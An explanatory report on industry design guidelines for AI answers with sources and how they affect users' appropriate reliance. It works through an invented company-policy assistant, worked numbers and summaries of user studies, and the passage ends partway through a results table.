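# Design guidelines for AI-generated text with sources, and their effect on users' trust

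## What it means to trust a generated answer appropriately

Many AI tools, including some search engines and the assistants that companies set up for their own staff, now answer questions with a few paragraphs of generated text and links to sources. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, so readers have to decide which ones to act on. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published guidelines on designing such tools so that people accept right answers and catch wrong ones. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, call that goal appropriate reliance. It is easy to confuse with getting people to trust the tool more, which is a different goal.

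### An assistant for company policy

At an imaginary company, staff can ask an AI assistant about leave, expenses and travel. An employee asks whether she can carry unused holiday into next year. The assistant replies that staff may carry over up to five days and must use them by the end of March, and links to section 4 of the leave policy.

Two pieces of software produce that reply. A search component finds passages in the company's files that seem relevant to the question. A language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, then uses the question and those passages to write the answer, with links. The result is a grounded answer, meaning generated text that draws on documents the system has retrieved. The passages make a faithful answer more likely but do not guarantee one, because the model is still producing likely text,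 and a likely sentence may have no basis in the policy.

Suppose the policy allows five days, but only with a manager's written approval. The assistant might invent a limit of ten days. It might give the correct figure but link it to the page on sick leave, which is a failure of citation support, the match between a claim and its cited source. Or it might leave out the approval requirement, so that the employee loses her five days even though everything in the answer is true.

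Readers notice some kinds of error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one piece of model-written reasoning about a moral judgement on a scene shown in picture and text. Some pieces were sound, and others contained an error the researchers had planted. Of the readers whose piece contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% for an invented detail and 39% for an omission. Even the 39% overstates how many noticed the omission, since about 15% of readers given a sound piece also reported an error. These readers could see the scene. An employee who has not opened the policy has nothing to compare the answer with, and would presumably do worse.

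### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for relying too much or too little on a generated answer come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories that predates language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these failures misuse and disuse, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which drew the research together, connected both to trust. It includes two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

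In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. For a generated answer, trust is the user's belief that the system or the answer is right, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the answer, for instance by booking a holiday based on it.

People's trust in an AI system does not always match their reliance on it. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts software that predicts reoffending but still bases a sentence on it because there is no alternative. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. It also describes people who say they trust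 an AI system but do not use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the actual reliability of the system or answer. Lee and See, who take the idea from Muir's work in the 1980s and later studies, add a second property called resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the policy assistant is right four times in five and the employee believes exactly that, her trust in the system is well calibrated. But if she has the same 80% trust in every answer, she cannot tell which ones are wrong. Lee and See also want trust to be specific to functions and moments. The assistant might handle questions about leave well and foreign tax badly, or give wrong answers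 for a month after the company revises a policy.

### The four outcomes

Overreliance means that a user accepts a generated answer that is wrong or incomplete, and underreliance means that a user rejects one that is right.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance: she plans around the five days | Underreliance: she doubts the answer and lets the five days lapse |
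| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance: she saves up ten days and loses five | Appropriate reliance: she doubts the ten days and asks the personnel office |

The layout follows one in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk by Liao, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Liao explains that it fits generated text imperfectly because most of the research behind it concerned systems that gave a single verdict, such as a diagnosis, which a person accepted or rejected. A generated answer can be partly right, and a reader can keep one point, edit another and ignore the rest.

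Another objection is that the table counts bad luck as overreliance. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and the employee would otherwise be guessing, accepting its answer is sensible, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore distinguishes grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy, where deferring is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

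Liao's talk includes a simple model of such a strategy. Let *Pm* be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *Ph* the chance that she would be right alone, *R* the reward for being right and *L* the loss from being wrong. The expected value of relying on the AI is *Pm·R* − (1 − *Pm*)*L*, and that of answering alone is *Ph·R* − (1 − *Ph*)*L*. The difference is (*Pm* − *Ph*)(*R* + *L*), so she should rely on the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. Someone who has never read the leave policy has a low *Ph*, so even a mediocre assistant is more likely to be right about it than she is.

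She can also open the policy, and the model extends to that option. Verification means checking an answer against its sources or other evidence before using it. If checking settles the matter and takes effort *c*, it is better than relying on the answer when (1 − *Pm*)(*R* + *L*) is greater than *c*, that is, when the chance of error times what is at stake exceeds the effort of checking. A user with an inflated *Pm* will skip checks she should make. A design can help by correcting *Pm* or lowering *c*.

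### Moving trust and calibrating it

Suppose the policy assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. The company tries two additions to the plain answer: a reassuring badge and a feature that makes errors easier to see. All the numbers are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good outcomes (right accepted plus wrong rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 |
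| With the badge | 72 of 80 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 79 |
| With errors easier to see | 72 of 80 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 87 |

The badge raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, so it increases users' trust without calibrating it. Users still accept right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as before. Outcomes improve because the assistant is right 80% of the time, so most of the additional answers users accept are right. The other feature widens the gap to 65 points.

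Whether the badge helps depends on the assistant's accuracy. If acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by the same amount *d*, and the assistant is right with probability *p*, the share of good outcomes changes by *d*(2*p* − 1), which is a gain if accuracy is above 50% and a loss if it is below. With an assistant that is right 40 times in 100, the same badge reduces good outcomes from 60 to 57. This calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. In the table, users accepted twelve more right answers and three more wrong ones with the badge, so it does harm on balance if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

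How often people accept answers is, by itself, a poor measure of whether they trust them appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three and that people follow two times in three. Between 33.3% and 100% of their decisions will be correct, depending on which recommendations they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction in its formal definition of reliance, which separates the probability of following a recommendation from the difficulty of telling cases apart. Researchers have derived several measures from distinctions of this kind.

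Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran studies in which 1,626 people judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

A more recent experiment comes very close to the invented table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. People who saw only the AI's verdict followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. Others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. They followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less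 often (35.4%). Overall, they made more correct decisions than the first group, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, but agreeing with the AI every time would have scored 75%.

The drop in catching errors is less certain than the rise in following good advice, since only a quarter of the trials involved wrong advice and the difference across the four versions of the display was not statistically significant. It is clearer that people responded when they could see the AI's two partial assessments agree, but not when they could see them disagree. The researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was not evidence that its advice was right. Yet when people could see agreement, they overrode wrong advice 25% of the time instead of 37.5%.

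People sometimes make more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its view 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, they lost more by keeping their own view than by trusting the AI too readily. The paper separates discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from response bias, a general readiness to take advice, and finds that people discriminated poorly and were too reluctant to take advice. However, the participants had formed an opinion before they saw the advice, and someone asking about carried-over leave often has not.

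### Why fluent text hides its errors

Writing a polished, specific paragraph used to take effort and usually some knowledge, so readers could reasonably take polish as a sign of competence. A language model can produce polished text with or without that knowledge. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people rated true passages and fluent false ones. The false passages scored 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. The sample is too small to show that readers see no difference, but the result gives no sign that they rate true passages higher. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and fluent.

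*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect for length. People estimated, from a model's explanation alone, how likely its answer was to be correct. They guessed too high, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length brought no extra accuracy. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. That choice may explain some of the overestimate, but it less easily explains the effect of length.

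Even careful readers may struggle to tell from the writing alone whether a generated answer is right. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) studied 3,019 confident short answers from a small language model that runs on Apple devices. They trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that any user can see, including length, readability and hedging words. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Larger models may leave different traces. A person who knows the subject has more to go on than those features, but people usually ask about things they don't know.

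In the experiment by Park and colleagues, confident wording also made readers less likely to report an error. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust stayed about the same, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations and orderly structure among the features that make model output seem expert. If the system invented a ten-day limit, the employee would see it in the same tidy sentence as the true five-day limit, with the same link to section 4.

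## What the published guidelines ask designers to do

If readers cannot judge a generated answer by its wording, they need help from the interface. Most published advice on designing that interface comes from software companies, and some of it is older than the tools it now covers. Microsoft and Google issued general guidelines in 2019, when the AI in everyday products mostly recommended songs, planned routes and sorted email. IBM and Apple later wrote guidance for generated content. A framework Microsoft published in 2025 fits the policy assistant best because it specifically covers answers based on retrieved documents.

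### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

By 2019 researchers had been giving advice on the design of AI products for more than twenty years, but it was scattered across papers, press articles and companies' internal notes. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 recommendations and sorted them into 35 concepts. They dropped those that were too vague to design for, too specific to one kind of product or not particular to AI. "Build trust" went at this stage, as too vague. Eleven members of the team tried the remaining 20 guidelines on 13 products and features, then merged, split and cut them until they had 18. Each is a short instruction that begins with a verb, so that a designer can look at a screen and decide whether it complies. Three matter most for generated answers:

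- Guideline 1: "Make clear what the system can do."
- Guideline 2: "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do."
- Guideline 11: "Make clear why the system did what it did."

The policy assistant could follow guideline 1 by opening with a list of the topics it covers. To follow guideline 2, it would also have to indicate how often it is wrong, which is harder. An early draft of the guidelines combined the two as "Set appropriate expectations", and even after the final rewording, five of eleven experts found them hard to tell apart. The difference matters for calibration because an employee who knows that the assistant covers leave still doesn't know how often it is wrong about leave.

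For guideline 11, the obvious explanation to show is the passage that the search component found. That would help the user check the answer, but it would not explain why the language model wrote ten days when the passage gives five.

Under Guideline 10, a system should also ask a question or do less when it is unsure what the user wants. The assistant might therefore ask which country the employee works in before it answers.

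To find out whether designers could use the guidelines, the team asked 49 practitioners to look for each one in a product they knew. The 20 products came from ten categories, two from each, ranging from web search to activity trackers. The practitioners found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. Guidelines 2 and 11 were among those that products broke most often. Some products followed a guideline only weakly. For example, one practitioner credited a music service with following guideline 2 because it introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like", which implies that the suggestions could be wrong but doesn't indicate how often.

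The team then reworded nine guidelines, and the eleven experts preferred the new wording for all but one. The study gives decent evidence that designers understand the guidelines and can recognise them in products, although most of these designers worked for one large software company. The team did not measure whether people made better decisions with products that followed the guidelines, and none of the features tested wrote paragraphs of text.

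### Google, IBM and Apple

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team drew on academic research and input from more than a hundred Google employees and outside experts for its *People + AI Guidebook* (2019). The book has six chapters, with worksheets and case studies. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compares it with Microsoft's and Apple's guidance of the time. Microsoft's set was the smallest, and only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its guidelines.

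Google's advice is closer to the idea of calibration. Google PAIR's chapter *Explainability + Trust* starts from the position that users should not trust an AI product completely and should know when to apply their own judgement. Its main example is an imaginary app that recommends running routes. Google advises that the app tell the user its routes don't account for street lighting, so that she can consider the lighting herself, rather than give a general warning to be careful in the evening. The equivalent for the policy assistant would be a note, under any answer that a contract might override, that it cannot see individual contracts.

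The amount of explanation should also depend on the stakes. In Google's example, a navigation app doesn't need to explain its arrival time to a daily commuter, but it should tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. Similarly, the policy assistant could state its limitations when it answers a question about parental leave but leave them out when the question is about the office dress code.

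Some of the chapter's advice is about raising trust, and this advice fits generated answers less well. Google suggests that a new product can "jump-start initial trust" by pointing to third parties that users already trust. The running app does this with a few routes taken from the local parks department's website. But in a generated answer, a link to the company handbook could raise trust in the same way for a sentence the handbook does not support.

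The latest date on the Guidebook's welcome page is May 2021, but Google has revised its advice since. Google's *People-centered AI*, a 2024 conference session, applies a "recently updated" Guidebook to generative products. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a copy in an online collection, lists five newer principles: giving users the right degree of control, matching the AI to how people really behave, continuing to revise safety measures, adapting to feedback, and improving the parts of work and play that people enjoy. These are broader than the 2021 chapter and do not mention citations, so the older chapter is probably more useful to designers of grounded answers.

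IBM's researchers published six principles for generative AI in 2024. They ask designers to design responsibly and to design for users' mental models, appropriate trust and reliance, co-creation, imperfection and generative variability, which is IBM's term for a model's ability to give different outputs for the same input. An employee who asks twice about carried-over holiday might get "five days" and then "up to a week", and she needs to know that this can happen. To encourage appropriate trust and reliance, IBM recommends giving a rationale for each output and adding friction, a deliberate step that makes users stop or think before they accept an answer. To design for imperfection, it recommends making uncertainty visible. Like Microsoft's team, IBM's team consulted designers and tried the principles on existing products. It also used them to design two applications of its own.

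Apple followed in June 2025, when it added a page on generative AI to its design guidance, according to the guidance's change log, *What's new*. A revision in June 2026 added advice on letting people refine results and on giving them feedback while the system generates content. On this page, Apple asks developers to tell people where an app uses AI and what the feature can and cannot do. A separate page on machine learning covers confidence and "attribution", Apple's word for showing the basis of a result.

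Many companies also have rules for particular screen elements. SAP's *AI Notice*, for example, specifies a notice that tells users which content is AI-generated and reminds them to double-check it. SAP's stated reason for the notice is "achieving transparency and building trust". These aims can conflict, because a notice that makes people doubt a poor system will lower their trust in it.

### Microsoft's framework on overreliance

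Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) also published as a technical report, is narrower than any of these. It applies where generated content draws on a reliable source of data, such as a specialist database or web search results. Its stated aim is appropriate reliance. Product teams assess the risk of overreliance, choose methods to reduce it, and test whether those methods work.

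The risk assessment covers the system's mistakes, the impact of accepting them and the characteristics of the users. For the policy assistant it might look like this:

| Risk factor | What Microsoft tells the team to find out | The policy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | What kinds occur, how often, and how easily users can detect them | Invented limits, wrong links and missing conditions, of which missing conditions are the hardest to notice |
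| Impact | What users lose by accepting a mistake, and how this differs between uses | Five days of holiday in one case, weeks of parental pay in another |
| Users | How much they know about AI, the subject and the task, and how far they already trust AI | New staff, who have never read the policy, ask the most questions |

For the first row, the team can measure errors systematically, collect user complaints and try red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke failures. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline that would follow if users relied on the product too much. In its example, a company loses millions after relying on faulty data from a generative AI product. The risk is high in this example because documents with missing information could lead to costly business decisions, and because the users are new to their jobs and know little about AI.

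Microsoft adds that frequent mistakes are more likely to reach users, while rare ones may be harder to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff ask the assistant 1,000 questions a month, it gets 100 wrong, and they accept half of those wrong answers, or 50. The company then improves the assistant so that it gets only 20 wrong. Because staff now rarely see a mistake, they grow less watchful and accept 80% of the wrong answers, or 16. They accept a larger share of the wrong answers but far fewer in total, so a team that tracked only one of these figures would misjudge the change.

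Having assessed the risk, the team works towards three goals.

**Realistic mental models.** A mental model is a user's idea of what a system does and how it works. Microsoft wants users to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes and how often, and to understand in simple terms how it produces an answer. It refers teams to guidelines 1, 2 and 11 for this. Suggested methods include introductory screens, disclaimers, tooltips and messages shown while the user waits. One question for the team is whether users realise that the system generates text rather than only retrieving it. An employee who sees a link to section 4 could easily assume that the sentence beside it is quoted from that section. A short message while she waits ("Writing an answer from the leave policy") would help correct that.

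**Signals of when to verify.** These signals are meant to make mistakes easy to spot. Microsoft suggests showing uncertainty, for instance by highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability, and adding friction, such as confirmation dialogues, extra time to think or an AI critique of the answer. The policy assistant could highlight "ten days" if the model gave the number a low probability. It could also ask the employee to confirm that she has read the conditions before it passes her plan to the leave system. Microsoft considers the risk higher when the AI can act before the user can review its output, as it could if the assistant booked the leave itself.

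**Easier verification.** The last goal is to reduce the mental effort of checking. The team asks whether sources and explanations are easy to find, reliable, and accessible to people with disabilities. The policy assistant currently links to the top of a long page, so this could mean linking directly to the paragraph that contains the condition about written approval.

In terms of Liao's model, realistic mental models correct *Pm*, the user's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Signals let users adjust that estimate for each answer, and easier verification lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

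Easier verification can matter even with a very accurate assistant. Suppose a wrong decision would leave the employee five working days, or 2,400 minutes, worse off than a right one. If she thinks the assistant is right 99% of the time, checking is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 24 minutes. At 99.9%, the limit falls to 2.4 minutes. Searching a long policy for the right clause would then take more time than it saves on average, but glancing at a highlighted paragraph would still be worthwhile.

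Microsoft describes overreliance as an unsolved problem and warns that "many overreliance mitigations can backfire". Explanations can raise users' trust even when they are incorrect, and "the mere presence of sources can make users trust AI outputs more". This effect of sources complicates the goal of easier verification, because sources are one of the main ways to achieve it. An employee who opens the link to section 4 can find the missing condition. One who only sees the link learns nothing about whether the answer is right but may feel more confident in it, as with the reassuring badge in the earlier example. Whether sources help overall therefore depends on how many people open them and how much they raise the confidence of people who don't.

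The framework's risk assessment covers only overreliance, although its stated aim is also for users to accept correct answers. Berger and colleagues found that people lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. A company that assessed only the risks Microsoft lists could add so many warnings and confirmation steps that staff stopped using an assistant that was usually right.

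The framework also assumes that the underlying documents are reliable. If last year's leave policy is still on the company's intranet, an employee can follow the link, find her answer confirmed there, and still lose her holiday because the rules have changed.

### Official texts

Governments have also written about overreliance, in more general terms. The Generative AI Profile, voluntary guidance published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2024, includes overreliance among the risks that arise from how people and AI systems work together. It advises organisations to check the sources and citations in a system's output both before release and during use. These checks do not replace checking by the user.

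The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. Providers of high-risk systems, which include some that companies use to hire or manage staff, must also design them so that a person can oversee them and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. The Act originally set the same date for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying their rules by up to 16 months. An assistant that only answers questions about leave is probably not high-risk, so its provider would have to identify it as AI but would not have to help users catch its errors.

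### The guidelines compared

The five sets of company guidelines differ most in what they ask for beyond a warning.

| | Warnings | Sources | Ease of checking | Uncertainty | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues | State what the system can do and how often it errs | Explain why it acted as it did | Make errors easy to correct | Ask the user, or do less, when in doubt | No guideline |
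| Google PAIR | State limits before and during use | Name the data behind an output | Explain more when stakes are high | Decide whether and how to show confidence | Return control to the user when risk is high |
| IBM | Teach users that outputs vary | Give a rationale for each output | Assess outputs by measures suited to the subject | Make it visible | Add it to prevent overreliance |
| Apple | Say where the app uses AI and what it can do | Show the basis of a result | Let people refine results | Express confidence in familiar terms | Keep people in charge of decisions |
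| Microsoft (2025) | Introductory screens, disclaimers, tooltips | Provide them, but test their effect on trust | Reduce the effort of checking | Highlight doubtful words or express doubt in words | Confirmation steps, time to think, AI critiques |

A designer could follow much of the 2019 advice by giving a policy assistant an opening list of topics, a warning that it makes mistakes and a link to the leave policy. The employee could see all three and still lose her five days, because none of them draws her attention to the missing condition. To meet the 2025 framework as well, the designer would have to show her the relevant paragraph, mark doubtful parts of the answer and find out whether these changes help employees notice the condition.

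Speed is also a goal of the older guidelines. Under Microsoft's guidelines 7, 8 and 9, an AI feature should be efficient to call up, dismiss and correct. That suits a slide-layout suggestion, which a user can judge at a glance. With a generated answer, the efficient choice is usually to accept it, and designers add friction to discourage this.

### Tests of the guidelines on users

Many experiments test single features, such as disclaimers or citations, but fewer test a whole set of guidelines. In the most thorough of these, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate study for each of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, with 1,300 online participants in total. Two of the four researchers had helped to write the guidelines. The team wanted to find out how each guideline affects people's perceptions of a product; they considered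 earlier research to have already shown that the guidelines work.

A factorial survey is an experiment in which participants judge written descriptions. Each participant read about two fictional office products that were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. Some participants read that both products made mistakes but worked well "most of the time", and others read that they worked well only "sometimes". This let the researchers test whether a guideline had a different effect when the AI was worse. Participants rated each product on seven-point scales for qualities such as control, trust, reliability and usefulness, then chose the one they would prefer to use and explained why.

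Two of the 18 studies failed because participants did not notice the intended difference between the products. In the other 16, 904 of 1,043 participants (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share was lowest (61%) for showing information relevant to the user's current task and highest (98%) for making an explanation available.

The results for the three guidelines quoted above show how much a guideline's effect depends on the way a designer applies it. The test of guideline 1 compared two products that coach users on presentations. One listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, and the other only promised to improve the user's style. Of 64 participants, 55 preferred the product with the list, but the list's effects on the ratings were small and not statistically significant. Some participants took the more detailed description to mean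 that the product could do more, although the researchers had tried not to overstate its abilities.

Guideline 2 was one of the two failures. The product that followed it introduced slide designs with "you might like", and the one that broke it used "you will like". Of the 60 participants who had read attentively, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Small pilot tests had not revealed the problem. This research therefore has no result for the guideline that bears most directly on calibration. Practitioners in the 2019 study had accepted "we think you'll like" as an example of following the guideline, so trained designers recognised the hedge as a statement about quality, which most ordinary readers missed.

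For guideline 11, the products were spreadsheets that recommended charts, and one of them offered an explanation of its recommendations. All but one of the 65 participants preferred the spreadsheet that offered an explanation. They also trusted it more. The effect size was 0.14, so the guideline accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in trust ratings, which the researchers class as a medium effect. However, participants read only that an explanation was available, and never saw the explanation itself. Li and colleagues call the result concerning because people might trust a system merely because it offers an explanation. Microsoft later described the same hazard for sources.

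### Why the ratings do not show calibration

Participants in these surveys read that a product sometimes made mistakes, but they saw no mistakes and had no answers to accept or reject. A higher trust rating could mean that they understood the product better or that they had become too trusting, and the surveys could not show which.

The scoring makes this worse. The researchers asked about suspicion and expectation of harm, then reversed those scores so that less suspicion counted as a better experience. That is reasonable for many office features, but an employee using an assistant that invents limits should be suspicious of some of its answers, and a design that made her suspicious would score badly.

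The comparison between better and worse AI is the closest to a test of calibration. A design that calibrates trust should widen the gap between people's trust in a good product and their trust in a poor one. Offering an explanation narrowed this gap, because it raised trust more when the product worked well only "sometimes". The narrowing was too small to count as substantial by the study's own standard, so it is only weak evidence that explanations harm calibration, but the comparison gives no sign that they help.

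Tone had a similar effect on some participants. For guideline 5, on social norms, one writing tool politely suggested changes and the other told users they had made a mistake. Most people preferred the polite tool. Thirteen of the 18 who chose the blunt one liked its tone, and one wrote that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". The description gave no reason to think the blunt tool was more accurate.

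Participants were also unusually favourable towards AI (82% supported developing it further), and they answered after reading a description, not after weeks of using a product. The researchers present the method as an inexpensive way to compare ideas before building anything, and it is useful for that. For instance, it showed that some people disliked features that tracked their activity, which a designer would want to know early.

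*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) reanalyses data from the same 1,043 participants to see which kinds of people each guideline served. People with different approaches to solving problems again preferred products that followed a guideline, although the size of the benefit varied between groups. The preference for compliant products therefore seems less likely to be an artefact of averaging. Because the analysis uses the same ratings, it cannot show whether anyone would have caught a wrong answer.

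### How designers use the guidelines

In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, product managers and other practitioners about Google's Guidebook. Several of the researchers worked at Google. The practitioners used the book to solve design problems, but also to teach themselves and colleagues about AI, communicate with engineers and write guidelines for their own companies. They lacked help at an earlier stage, when a team decides which problem to solve and whether AI is suitable for it. The influence of published guidelines is therefore hard to trace from a finished interface, since much of it may be in team discussions or in internal documents based on the original.

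Designers also depend on other people to carry out the advice. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) reports hour-long interviews with people who build AI products about whether and how they referred to published guidelines. In conventional software, a designer can specify a screen and hand it to engineers. The interviews indicate that this works poorly for AI products, because the design of the screen depends on details of the model and its data that designers often cannot see. Teams got around this by sharing rough prototypes and technical details across roles.

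Guideline 2 illustrates the difficulty. In a few minutes, the designer of the policy assistant can write a sentence about how often it is wrong, but someone else has to measure the error rate. That means collecting real questions from staff, having the personnel office judge the answers, and repeating both steps whenever the company changes the model or the policy. Without that work, the designer can say little more than that the assistant can make mistakes.

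## Warning users and making them pause

Many chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, already show a line on the chat screen warning that their answers may be wrong. Adding this line takes a designer almost no effort. Stronger measures take more, such as making users read about the product's limits before they start or pause before they accept an answer.

### Three kinds of warning

A first-use message appears once, before the employee asks anything, and can explain what the policy assistant covers and where it tends to fail. A standing disclaimer stays on the screen. A warning tied to one answer appears only when that answer needs it, such as "Your contract may set different terms" under an answer about notice periods.

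A general warning lowers users' trust in every answer, reliable or not. To help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, a warning has to be specific, either naming in advance the topics the system handles less reliably or appearing beside a doubtful answer.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the usual disclaimer on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one. The trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Its results are consistent with a warning that roughly halves the odds of a change, or one that more than doubles them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight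 that people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. A new employee who has never read the leave policy might react more strongly to a warning. Still, the result gives the company no reason to count on its disclaimer.

A longer message does change what people think of a tool. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 384 US adults cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a health conversation that had gone wrong. Another 116 people saw only the standard disclaimer. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among the rest. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Adding an explanation of how language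 models make such errors had no clear effect.

The cards did not make people feel better able to decide when to use AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer group, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did not have to accept or reject answers, so it is unclear whether their lower trust was better calibrated. Encouragingly, the cards reduced people's preference for a chatbot over ordinary search for medical questions, but not clearly for lifestyle advice or emotional company.

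For the policy assistant, this favours an introduction about leave and pay over one about AI in general. It might help new users most, because trust in the experiment fell further among people who knew less about AI. But the participants were paid to read the cards, whereas employees looking for an answer can click past them.

### How a warning lowers both acceptance rates

Suppose the company in the earlier invented example replaces the reassuring badge with a stern general warning, and users accept both right and wrong answers 15 percentage points less often. They now accept 48 of the 80 right answers instead of 60, and 7 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 10. Users avoid three more errors but miss twelve more right answers, so good outcomes fall from 70 to 61.

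This happens because the warning makes users doubt the answers without helping them tell which ones are wrong, so they become more reluctant to rely on any of them. A team that measured only overreliance would see it fall from 50% to 35% and might call the warning a success.

Whether the doubt helps her depends on what she does next. If it lowers her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 99% to 95%, then with five days of holiday at stake, she should be willing to spend up to two hours checking instead of 24 minutes. If the answer is right and the leave policy is one click away, she loses a few minutes confirming it. If she can't find the policy, she may reject the right answer and let her holiday lapse.

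### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both acceptance rates in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read advice the researchers had generated with GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right on about half of the logic questions, and for the jars it ranged from far too low to far too high. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

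One group saw the advice alone. Another saw it with the disclaimer "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. Such highlighting had reduced overreliance in an earlier search experiment. The rest received advice that implied the answer without stating it. For a question about a jar, it gave the steps of the calculation without the final result.

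The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as wrong if it would not have improved her estimate, and she counts as following it if she moved her estimate towards it at all.

| Task and version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Logic: disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
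| Logic: highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Logic: implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jars: advice alone | 91% | 85% | 6 |
| Jars: disclaimer | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Jars: highlighting | 93% | 77% | 16 |
| Jars: implied answer | 67% | 57% | 10 |

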